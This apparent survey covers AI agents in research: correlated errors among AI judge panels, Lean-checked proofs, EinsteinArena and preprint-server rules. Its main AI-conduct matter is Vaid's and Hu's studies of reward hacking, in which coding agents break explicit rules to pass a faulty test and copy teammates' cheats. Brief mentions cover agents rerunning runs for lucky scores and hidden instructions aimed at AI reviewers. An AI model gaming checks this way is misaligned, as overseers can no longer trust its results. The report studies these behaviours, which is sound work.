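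Language models can all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 problems from MATH-500, the benchmark AgentRxiv had used. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% that a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted. The answer key could be wrong for a few of these problems, in which case correct answers would have been marked wrong.

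### Panels of current models

Three studies applied the formula to panels of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked models whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models pick the better of two answers on two datasets. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check labels for products in online shops.

| Panel | Average *r* | Worth in independent judges |
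|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven model families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56–0.60 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.41–0.44 | 1.9–2.0 |
| The same six plus five small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19–0.25 | 3.1–3.8 |

In Kohli's test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. The panel got 72.0% right, and its best member got 71.8%. Rewording the prompt or making the models' output more random made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made their errors slightly more alike. An estimate based on pooled answers from 100 people per item found that human panels were worth roughly twice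 as much as the model panel.

A panel whose members make correlated errors can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, even though its 21 votes were equivalent to fewer than three independent votes.

### Mixing models and mixing evidence

Using different model families helps only somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

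Much of the overlap between two reviewers' errors comes from each model's own error rate. Two reviewers who each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them even if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.36, they would both accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces this to 8.2%. A more accurate second reviewer from the same family may therefore be better than a weaker one from a different family.

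Hossain and colleagues got a larger gain in independence by adding weaker models to strong ones. On one dataset, the mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to twice as many independent judges as the six frontier models, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On the other dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate than those three, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents, draws its review panels from different model families where it can.

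Reviews of real papers show a similar pattern. In the study of AI reviewers by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 45 scientists rated criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. Three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the things the humans had commented on, but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had not been raised by any human, and replacing one human with one AI hardly reduced the variety of a panel's criticisms, so the first AI reviewer adds more than the second or third.

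None of these studies gave the members of a panel different evidence, though other results suggest that doing so would help. The auditing model in Luo's study, for example, caught far more faults once it could read the logs and code. Five reviewers who see only the text will all miss a script that overwrites failed attempts, even if their models come from different companies. One reviewer could instead read the code, another recompute the numbers and a third search the literature. A majority vote would then be the wrong way to combine their verdicts, because the reviewer who finds the script is right even if the other four noticed nothing.

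Shared weaknesses also make AI reviewers easier to manipulate. Submissions have carried hidden instructions aimed at AI reviewers, and Torres notes that a researcher has found some in published papers. Authors may also be able to raise their scores without breaking any rules. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that automated rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points without improving the science. It also found that AI reviewers' scores for ICLR 2026 papers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Agreement between AI reviewers may partly reflect a shared preference for certain writing styles.

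### Vaid's test of whether cheating spreads

The panel formula treats reviewers as fixed, but agents can change their behaviour after seeing what others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments, each with its design, main outcome and analysis fixed in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played, and about four fifths of this total ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

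Each agent got a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could stay within the rules by handing in working code and leaving that one test unpassed, or by pointing out that the test was wrong.

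Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass by breaking these rules, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required for that one input. In most of the experiments, a program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models confirmed them without being told which condition the agent had been in.

In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The results below are all for GPT-5.6 Luna, but they come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

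| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Some agents cheated without an earlier example to follow. In new teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

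Other OpenAI models also copied cheats. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But this doesn't show that Anthropic's models are immune in general. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of cheat and found nearly the opposite ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 cheated in fewer than 1%.

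### Why rejecting a cheat isn't enough

Rejecting a cheat made agents less likely to copy it, but many still did. In the experiment with an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the standards of most AI review, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat used one themselves. Vaid describes no comparison group with an empty record for that experiment, so it's hard to say how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway. When Vaid kept the cheat identical and changed only its label, most agents still copied it when it was labeled as rejected.

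Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission to cheat, and they often gave it as their reason. They can also learn how to cheat from the record, which contains working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the code.

Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate warned them in the team chat. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Where the warning appeared also mattered. An honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, had almost no effect. With the note, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 of 84 without it. On Agent AlphaXiv, where an agent withdrew its own paper after a warning, the editor had messaged the other agents directly.

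Hu and colleagues found that code review by the author or a separate verifier reduced the number of cheats that got through. But verifiers sometimes rejected honest solutions, so a stricter check can also keep out good work.

### New tasks and networks of 256 agents

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again on a second problem, even though the record for that problem was empty. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. The effect seems to have depended mostly on what was still in the conversation.

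Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 honest agents, and no submission had a label. The share of the remaining agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

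Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This gap alone doesn't prove that agents copied their neighbours, because they might all have faced the same temptation. But the same effect appeared in the smaller experiments, which controlled what each agent saw. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the networks, which is further evidence that cheating doesn't carry over easily from one problem to another.

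Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which cheating seems to have spread through a message board, but agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### How close this is to bad research practice

An agent that writes code to pass one faulty test resembles a researcher who adjusts an analysis until it passes review. Both satisfy the check without doing what it was meant to measure, and both may have seen others succeed that way. But Vaid's experiments used only programming problems, and most started with a planted cheat. The agents also had no honest way to pass, whereas a researcher whose idea fails can often publish a negative result.

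The rules are also less clear in research. Vaid's agents broke an explicit ban, but a research agent may not have been told how many training runs it can try before reporting the best one. Epoch's agents repeated runs in search of lucky scores without any peer showing them how. A practice that no rule forbids might spread more easily than an obvious cheat, though no experiment has tested this.

Vaid's agents could read the cheat in their teammates' code, but an agent that reads only a finished paper can't see that the author discarded 49 runs. It could still learn that papers that report large improvements and no failed runs get accepted.

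The weak carry-over to new problems is less reassuring on an archive than in a single conversation. Agents on AgentRxiv and Infinite read earlier work before starting their own, so even a new agent with no memory of one bad example may read another on the platform.

### What platforms should show

On any open platform, readers need the code and logs of accepted work to check it, but every agent can learn from the same files what passes. Hiding the files would make the claims harder to trust, and removing the "accepted" label wouldn't solve the problem, since cheating also spread through the networks without labels.

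Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to other agents before acceptance. For a scientific claim, a platform could rerun the code on data the author has never seen, or at least have a reviewer read the code before listing the paper as accepted. If a later check overturns the result, a notice on the original paper should help somewhat, as the audit note did. An objection in a separate record, as with nanopublications, is easy for an agent to miss.

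Agents4Science publishes rejected work, which lets people judge whether the reviewers were right. A platform could keep such work in the public archive but leave it out of the feed that agents read for ideas. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops cheating from spreading among agents, but nobody knows yet whether it would.

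## EinsteinArena and computer-checked proofs: claims a program can decide

AI reviewers can all miss the same mistake, but some mathematical claims don't need reviewers because a program can decide them. EinsteinArena, which researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI opened on March 19, 2026, accepts only such claims. Agents submit solutions to open mathematical problems, and a scoring program checks them. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the agents had set new records on 11 of the site's 15 problems.

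### 604 spheres

One of these problems is to find the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, as anyone can check by arranging coins around a coin of the same size. The exact number in eleven dimensions is unknown. The record there stood at 582 for about 40 years, then rose to 592 in 2022 and later to 593 with AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind.

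An agent submits the coordinates of the spheres' centres. If the spheres have radius 1, two of them overlap when their centres are less than 2 apart. The scoring program measures this distance for all 182,106 pairs of the 604 spheres and adds up any shortfalls from 2. The arrangement is valid if the total is exactly zero.

Readers can check the claim from the list of coordinates alone, so they don't have to trust the agent. Even if the agent discarded a million arrangements first, it has still shown that 604 spheres fit, whereas a classifier's 78% accuracy may be due to chance if the agent tried and discarded a hundred other methods. EinsteinArena therefore doesn't require operators to identify themselves, since even someone with a thousand accounts couldn't vote an invalid arrangement onto the leaderboard.

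Agents could improve each other's solutions because the best ones are public. One early family of arrangements stopped improving at a total overlap of 0.156. An agent then found a different family with an overlap of 0.0119, and others kept reducing it until an agent called KawaiiCorgi reached about 10⁻⁵⁰, but the spheres still overlapped. KawaiiCorgi found that the numbers describing the angles between centres were nearly all close to −2, 0 or 1. It rounded them to whole numbers and got an exact arrangement of 594 spheres. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the method to 604 spheres.

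They also had to repair the scoring program after launch. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it can't distinguish a distance of 2 from one that is 10⁻⁵⁰ shorter. The program now uses 80 digits. Agents can read the program's code and look for weaknesses, as Sakana AI's agent did with its speed test. But here anyone who distrusts the program can write another and run it on the same coordinates.

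### Which records count

| Problem | Goal | Earlier best | EinsteinArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 604 |
| Prime number theorem problem | Higher | 0.92129 | 0.99490 |
| Flat polynomials of degree 69 | Lower | 1.34093 | 1.28093 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9626 |
| Spreading 50 points over a sphere | Higher | 0.5134719 | 0.5134721 |
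| Packing 21 circles in a rectangle | Higher | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 |

The scoring program doesn't check whether a valid solution is a record or whether the improvement matters. The circle packing improved by about one part in 20 million. Bianchi and colleagues describe all 11 results as better than any earlier human or AI solution, but they also mention that people already had substantially better solutions to the prime number theorem problem, so that result may be a record only among AI systems. The scoring program for this problem checks ten million random points, so it could miss a violation elsewhere.

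The agents' explanations in the discussion forum are unchecked claims. According to Claw Times, James Zou, who helped create the site, told *Nature* that talk "is especially cheap for these AI agents". The paper credits the largest gains to interaction between agents, and the kissing-number submissions do build on each other. But the researchers didn't compare interacting agents with agents working alone for the same amount of time.

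### What Lean certifies

The 604 coordinates show that at least 604 spheres fit. Proving that 605 can't fit would require ruling out every possible arrangement of 605 spheres. Most open problems need this kind of general argument, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems.

A program can check such an argument if the author writes it in Lean, a formal proof language introduced in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean addresses a lack of trust, since no researcher can personally verify every result. The author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote it.

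But the formal statement may not mean what the author intended. Suppose an agent claims that a formula gives the exact number of solutions to some puzzle, and expresses this in Lean as "the true number minus the formula's number equals 0". Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A formula that always overshoots therefore satisfies the statement. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the statement is true in Lean's arithmetic. The agent should have stated that the two numbers are equal, or used integers, where 2 − 3 = −1.

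A definition can also mislead. In May 2025, González announced a Lean proof that a certain condition was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers (*MENTA v6*, González, 2025). González said the proof contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean. Five minutes later, a reader quoted a comment from the code that called its zeta function, the central object in the hypothesis, a "stub", or placeholder.

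Other differences are deliberate. One conjecture on a list from the American Institute of Mathematics is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function are simple. The Lean version covers all zeros, because mathematicians already know that the trivial ones are simple. An expert can see that this difference is harmless, but a program comparing the two statements might not detect that.

Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced a public registry of Lean-verified results and explained that a reader must check whether the proof compiles, whether it improperly adds axioms, and whether the formal statement matches the informal one. A tool called Comparator automates much of this. It builds the proof in an isolated environment, compares its theorem with a trusted statement, restricts the axioms and runs the kernel (*Humanize Olympiad Agents*, 2026). A reviewer still has to check that the trusted statement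 represents the problem correctly.

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is new either. *SolutionsX* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 AI had contributed to more than a hundred of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but many of these were rediscoveries of little-known published results.

### The matrix multiplication preprint

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page preprint about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The textbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications for two *n* × *n* matrices, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.371. In the preprint, OpenAI claims that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. An OpenAI preprint from October had already shown that 9/4 is achievable. Several researchers reproduced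 that result, and Shpilka (2026) explained it in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November preprint adds the claim that no method can do better.

The preprint comes with a Lean proof, but the two state different theorems.

| | Preprint | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted operations | Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | Addition, subtraction, multiplication |
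| Operations counted | Multiplications and divisions | All |
| Lowest possible exponent | 9/4 | 9/4 |
| Minimum for a given size | *n*^(9/4)/2, rounded up | None |

Lean therefore certifies that no method without division can beat 9/4. This leaves open whether division could help, but in 1973 Volker Strassen showed that over infinite number systems, such as the fractions, one can remove the divisions without changing the exponent.

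The Lean theorem does not verify the preprint's minimum for a given matrix size. For two 256 × 256 matrices, the preprint's formula gives a minimum of 131,072 multiplications or divisions. The theorem describes only how the number of these operations grows with *n*, so it would still be true if this minimum were wrong.

Torres also reported the missing division. Readers can find a gap like this without following the proof. They only have to compare the preprint's main theorem with a short file of definitions, as Maier did within a week.

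Some other OpenAI results have no Lean proof to compare. By November 25, the company's repository held 730 manuscripts, and about 42% of the main results had been formalised, according to 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026). In October, OpenAI withdrew three unformalised manuscripts after someone found a sign error. The company had given its model about 4,000 research questions in all, but the number of problems the model failed to solve does not affect whether a checked theorem is true.

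A paper's written argument can be wrong even when Lean has checked the right theorem. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, describes a preprint about OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid motion. In the preprint, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Lean's proof of the theorem still holds, but someone who studies the text may learn a faulty argument for it.

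### A correct proof that nobody understands

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, is that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. This alignment limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis (GRH) for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

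Alpöge published an archive of 175,187 Lean files but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the files contain about 17 million lines of code and no comments. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge said that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called this a joke and gave the length as 60,000 pages.

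Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof by an AI.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | People read the definitions and confirmed that it does |
| Does the code compile? | Independent mathematicians compiled the whole archive |
| Does it prove the stated theorem? | Two comparison tools confirmed this, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
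| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Lean's own checker and four independently written kernels accepted it |

People wrote the formal statement before this proof existed, so Alpöge couldn't choose a version that was easier to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the statement became part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the whole proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reran the checks and found that the main theorems depend on 1,484,729 formal definitions and results, any of which anyone can trace back to the axioms. No platform for agents has provenance this thorough, but the record is far too large for a person to follow the argument.

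A readable proof of GRH appeared on the same day, but its correctness soon came into question. *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) presented a draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had studied it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. The faulty submissions to the Journal of Agent Research were also readable, but their code didn't support their claims. Alpöge's proof, by contrast, is known to be correct but isn't readable.

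### GRH Polymath

Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis as a premise without understanding its proof, and thousands of published results already assume it. Alpöge's theorems cover only Dirichlet L-functions, and mathematicians would have to know why the method works to extend it to similar conjectures about broader families.

On November 24, 2026, the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed GRH Polymath, an open online collaboration to turn the Lean proof into one that people can read. According to Torres, its other goals are to coordinate checking and simplifying the proof, sort out the related literature, and study the new mathematics in the proof.

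There is already an outline to start from. Alpöge's argument builds on Stepanov's method, which proved a similar hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces this inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so far mainly setting out what people still have to understand.

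A checked proof should make this work easier. If volunteers think they have found a shorter argument for one step, they can write it in Lean to check whether it is valid. A shortened version of the whole Lean proof existed by November 25. But no program can tell whether an explanation makes sense to a person. A language model asked to summarise the code could also write a fluent account of a different argument. That kind of mismatch has already occurred with Navier-Stokes.

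It is unclear who should explain the proofs. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, and criticises OpenAI for leaving this to others. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) have invited volunteers to rewrite the company's manuscripts in *oai-math-revised*. Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that good explanations should earn the kind of academic credit traditionally given to new proofs. Without such credit, few researchers can justify spending years on somebody else's theorem.

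### What empirical science could borrow

Some empirical claims, most clearly forecasts, could get a checker almost as good as EinsteinArena's. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, describes a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention competition in which 39 eligible entries predicted hospital admissions for flu. A program scored them against the actual admissions, and Google's model came first. Forecasters can't tune a prediction to data that don't exist yet, and hospitals supply the outcome data. The winner of 39 may still have been a little lucky, and a good score one winter doesn't guarantee a good score the next.

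Programs can also check calculations in theoretical physics. *SolutionsX* stores solutions to the equations of supergravity, a theory of gravity, as code that a computer algebra program can check. The program can also test whether a new solution proposed by an agent satisfies the equations, but only observations can show whether the equations describe the real world.

In statistics, Lean could certify that a conclusion follows from the data and a list of assumptions. This would catch some errors in reasoning, such as treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect. But each experiment depends on its own assumptions, whereas mathematicians share a few axioms that they have examined for a century. A drug study may assume that the patients who dropped out were similar to those who stayed. If they weren't, the conclusion could be false even though the formal proof was valid.

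No program can determine from a data file or by rerunning the code whether someone invented the measurements, contaminated the cells or chose unusual patients.

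## arXiv, bioRxiv and MoltJournal: rules on who may submit and how much

When no program can determine whether a claim is true, a person has to read the paper, or at least decide whether it is worth reading. Agents have made papers easier to produce but haven't added any people to read them. arXiv has responded by limiting how many papers each person may submit. bioRxiv and medRxiv, the preprint servers for biology and medicine, rely more on rules about who may submit, and MoltJournal makes agents earn the right to publish by reviewing other agents' work.

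### 40,363 submissions in one month

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 per 100 submissions.

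Submissions grew fastest in cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, where they rose more than sixfold in two years. Submissions to the other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

Volunteer moderators check whether each paper is on topic, properly prepared and of some interest to the field before it goes online, but they don't review it. At five minutes per paper, moderating September's submissions would take about 3,400 hours. Giving each paper three two-hour reviews would take 242,000 hours, the full-time work of about 1,500 people for a month. A paper's presence on arXiv is therefore very weak evidence that its claims are true, as it was before AI.

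Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small group of authors submits many poor papers and takes up much of the moderators' time. According to a statement quoted by Gault (2026), other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv complains of thin papers on narrow questions, dense papers written by AI, and "salami" papers, in which researchers split one study into several articles.

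### Proof of acceptance, endorsements and bans

arXiv had already tightened its rules three times in the year before it introduced the cap.

| Date | New rule |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Authors of review articles and position papers in computer science must prove that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author; an academic email address alone is no longer enough |
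| May 2026 | Authors who submit AI-generated text that they clearly did not check get a one-year ban |
| October 2026 | Each submitter may send two papers a month |

Review articles were an obvious place to start restricting submissions, because a language model can write one from abstracts without doing any research. The Decoder reports that arXiv described many of the reviews it received as little more than an "annotated bibliography". Asking for proof of acceptance leaves the judgement to a journal or conference, but it also makes readers wait for peer review, a delay that preprints are supposed to avoid.

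An endorsement checks the person, not the paper. It probably keeps out some throwaway accounts, but it can't stop an established author from submitting an agent's work without reading it.

The ban applies to that author, and arXiv needs strong evidence to impose it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples are references to nonexistent papers and notes the model left in the text, such as an instruction to insert the actual results. An algorithm helps arXiv find suspect papers, and readers can report any that get through. After the ban, an author can ask to return. In some cases arXiv first wants peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts all restrictions after three such papers.

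A high threshold makes sense for such a severe penalty, since a program that fails to find a reference may have searched badly. But it also makes the rule easy to avoid. Before submitting, an agent could run a reference checker like the one at Agents4Science and fix any references it flagged, while leaving an invented accuracy figure in the results table. None of the three faults that the Journal of Agent Research's editor found in submitted code would have triggered the ban either.

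Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Even with perfect enforcement, the ban would mostly catch careless authors, but that is still useful because an author who leaves the model's instructions in the text has probably not checked the numbers.

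### Two submissions a month

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited submitters in every category to two new papers per calendar month. A 2024 limit of three active submissions at a time still applies. Moderators could already slow down unusually prolific submitters at their discretion, but now everyone has the same limit. By comparison, Infinite lets an agent publish 48 posts a day.

Rejected papers count towards the limit of two. This is harsh on someone who misjudges what arXiv accepts, but without it the cap would barely protect moderators. Suppose a poor paper has a 10% chance of getting through. If only accepted papers counted, a determined author would submit 20 on average to get two online, and moderators would have to look at all 20 instead of just two.

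Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out good practice for authors who use advanced AI tools and improves its own tools and procedures. Before AI, Boboris says, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to step in when someone far exceeded it.

The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. A ten-person laboratory could then submit 20 papers a month, while someone working alone with agents could submit two. At the speed of FARS, one automated system would produce about 287 papers in a 30-day month and would need 144 people to submit them all. Finding that many submitters would be hard for a single operator but much easier for a company that sells papers to many customers.

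The cap also affects which papers people submit. An author with ten drafts has a reason to pick the best two, and can no longer split one study into three papers and submit them all in the same month. But authors may pick the most impressive results over the most reliable ones. If an agent tries a hundred useless tricks and one appears to work by chance, its operator needs only one submission to publish that result, and the cap is another reason to leave out the other ninety-nine.

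### October's record

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Some prolific authors told the magazine there were explanations for their output.

That is 4.4% more than in September. Part of the increase may come from October's extra day, since submissions per day rose by only 1.1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. Neither figure shows that the cap failed, because submissions had been growing by almost 3% a month on average for two years and nobody knows how many arXiv would have received in October without the new rule.

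The total is also a poor measure of the cap's effect, because the cap affects only people who would otherwise have sent more than two papers a month. It would remove 3,600 papers, or about 9% of September's total, if 200 people had each been sending 20 a month, but none if 4,000 people had each been sending one AI-written paper. It would be better to check whether moderators now spend less time on each submitter's poor papers and whether good papers get through faster.

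October's figures show that the cap doesn't limit the total number of submissions. If 21,000 people submitted two papers each, the total would nearly match October's record, and agents make it easier for people who have never written a paper to submit one.

### A person who answers for the paper

openRxiv, the organisation that runs bioRxiv and medRxiv, has not yet seen the deluge that other archives have, although AI-assisted submissions are rising. In openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), published on October 20, it sets no general cap. It reserves the right to limit individual authors or decline their papers.

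bioRxiv's main requirement is that every author be a verifiable human being who belongs to an organisation that openRxiv can contact if someone alleges fraud. AI agents and people with no affiliation therefore can't be authors, however good their work is.

Authors may use AI at any stage, but they must shape and review the work, take responsibility for it, and contribute intellectually to its interpretation. Many made-up references, or a discussion section written entirely by AI, can lead to further review or rejection. Automated tools help with screening, but staff make every decision and authors can appeal. Human experts also screen potentially dangerous research, including purely computational work with biosecurity risks.

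GenRxiv, an archive for research that AI wrote or helped to write, also relies on human accountability. Authors must be people with an ORCID iD, a free identifier that researchers register for themselves. They promise that they have reviewed the work and checked it for accuracy. GenRxiv doesn't require them to say what the AI did, on the grounds that their responsibility is the same whatever it did. The site supplies a sentence that authors can give their agent, telling it to read the submission guide and prepare the manuscript.

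arXiv requires authors to disclose significant AI use. *Designing a Scientific System Ready for AI Generated Papers* goes further and proposes a preprint server that openly accepts AI-authored work, provided that it comes with detailed metadata about how the AI produced it. Disclosure helps because a reader who knows that an agent ran the experiment can look for the faults agents tend to have, such as placeholder code or undisclosed reruns. It also has drawbacks. Authors have more reason to hide AI's role if they are asked about it, and at Agents4Science the shares of human and AI work were only the authors' own estimates.

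### What a signature is worth

If a paper has a named author, readers can question that person and an institution can investigate them. MIT could investigate its student's preprint on AI and scientific discovery, but no institution could have investigated a preprint posted from an account that an agent had opened the day before.

A signature should also make the author check the work, but only if the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the time needed to look for it. Suppose 30% of an agent's papers have a serious flaw, readers discover one flaw in twenty, and being caught would set the author back by the equivalent of 1,000 hours of work. The expected loss from signing a paper unread is then 0.3 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 15 hours. If a proper check takes 20 hours, a purely self-interested author will skip it. Public code and logs change this calculation by making the check quicker and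 readers more likely to discover the flaw.

Even a conscientious author may be unable to check everything. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, posted a preprint in November 2026 that proposes a quantum theory of gravity. Torres reports that he acknowledges developing several of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using roughly 400 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At 0.75 words per token and 250 words per minute, reading them would take 20,000 hours. Much of this was probably the same text processed repeatedly, but even a tenth would take a working year to read.

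Chandrasekaran only needed to make sure that the final derivations hold, not to read all of it. Specialists in quantum gravity would have to judge whether they do, and none had commented publicly by late November. They can at least use the disclosure to see which parts to examine.

A mathematics paper can be correct without a human author, and naming one can mislead readers about who did the work. OpenAI's preprint on matrix multiplication named no human authors, so it would break openRxiv's rule on authorship, yet Lean had verified its central bound for methods without division. Eric Dolores-Cuenca of Yonsei University describes a paper mill that uses AI to solve important mathematical problems and sells the solutions to researchers, who submit them as their own. According to Torres, Dolores-Cuenca warns that tools for detecting AI text won't stop this, because the mathematics is sound and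 the buyer can rewrite the paper.

Such a paper would satisfy a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But the author couldn't explain the proof, extend it or repair a gap in it, and a university that hired the author because of the paper would get someone without the skills it seems to show. An archive that checks identities wouldn't detect the problem, because the author is a real person with a real employer.

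### MoltJournal replaces the editor-in-chief with software

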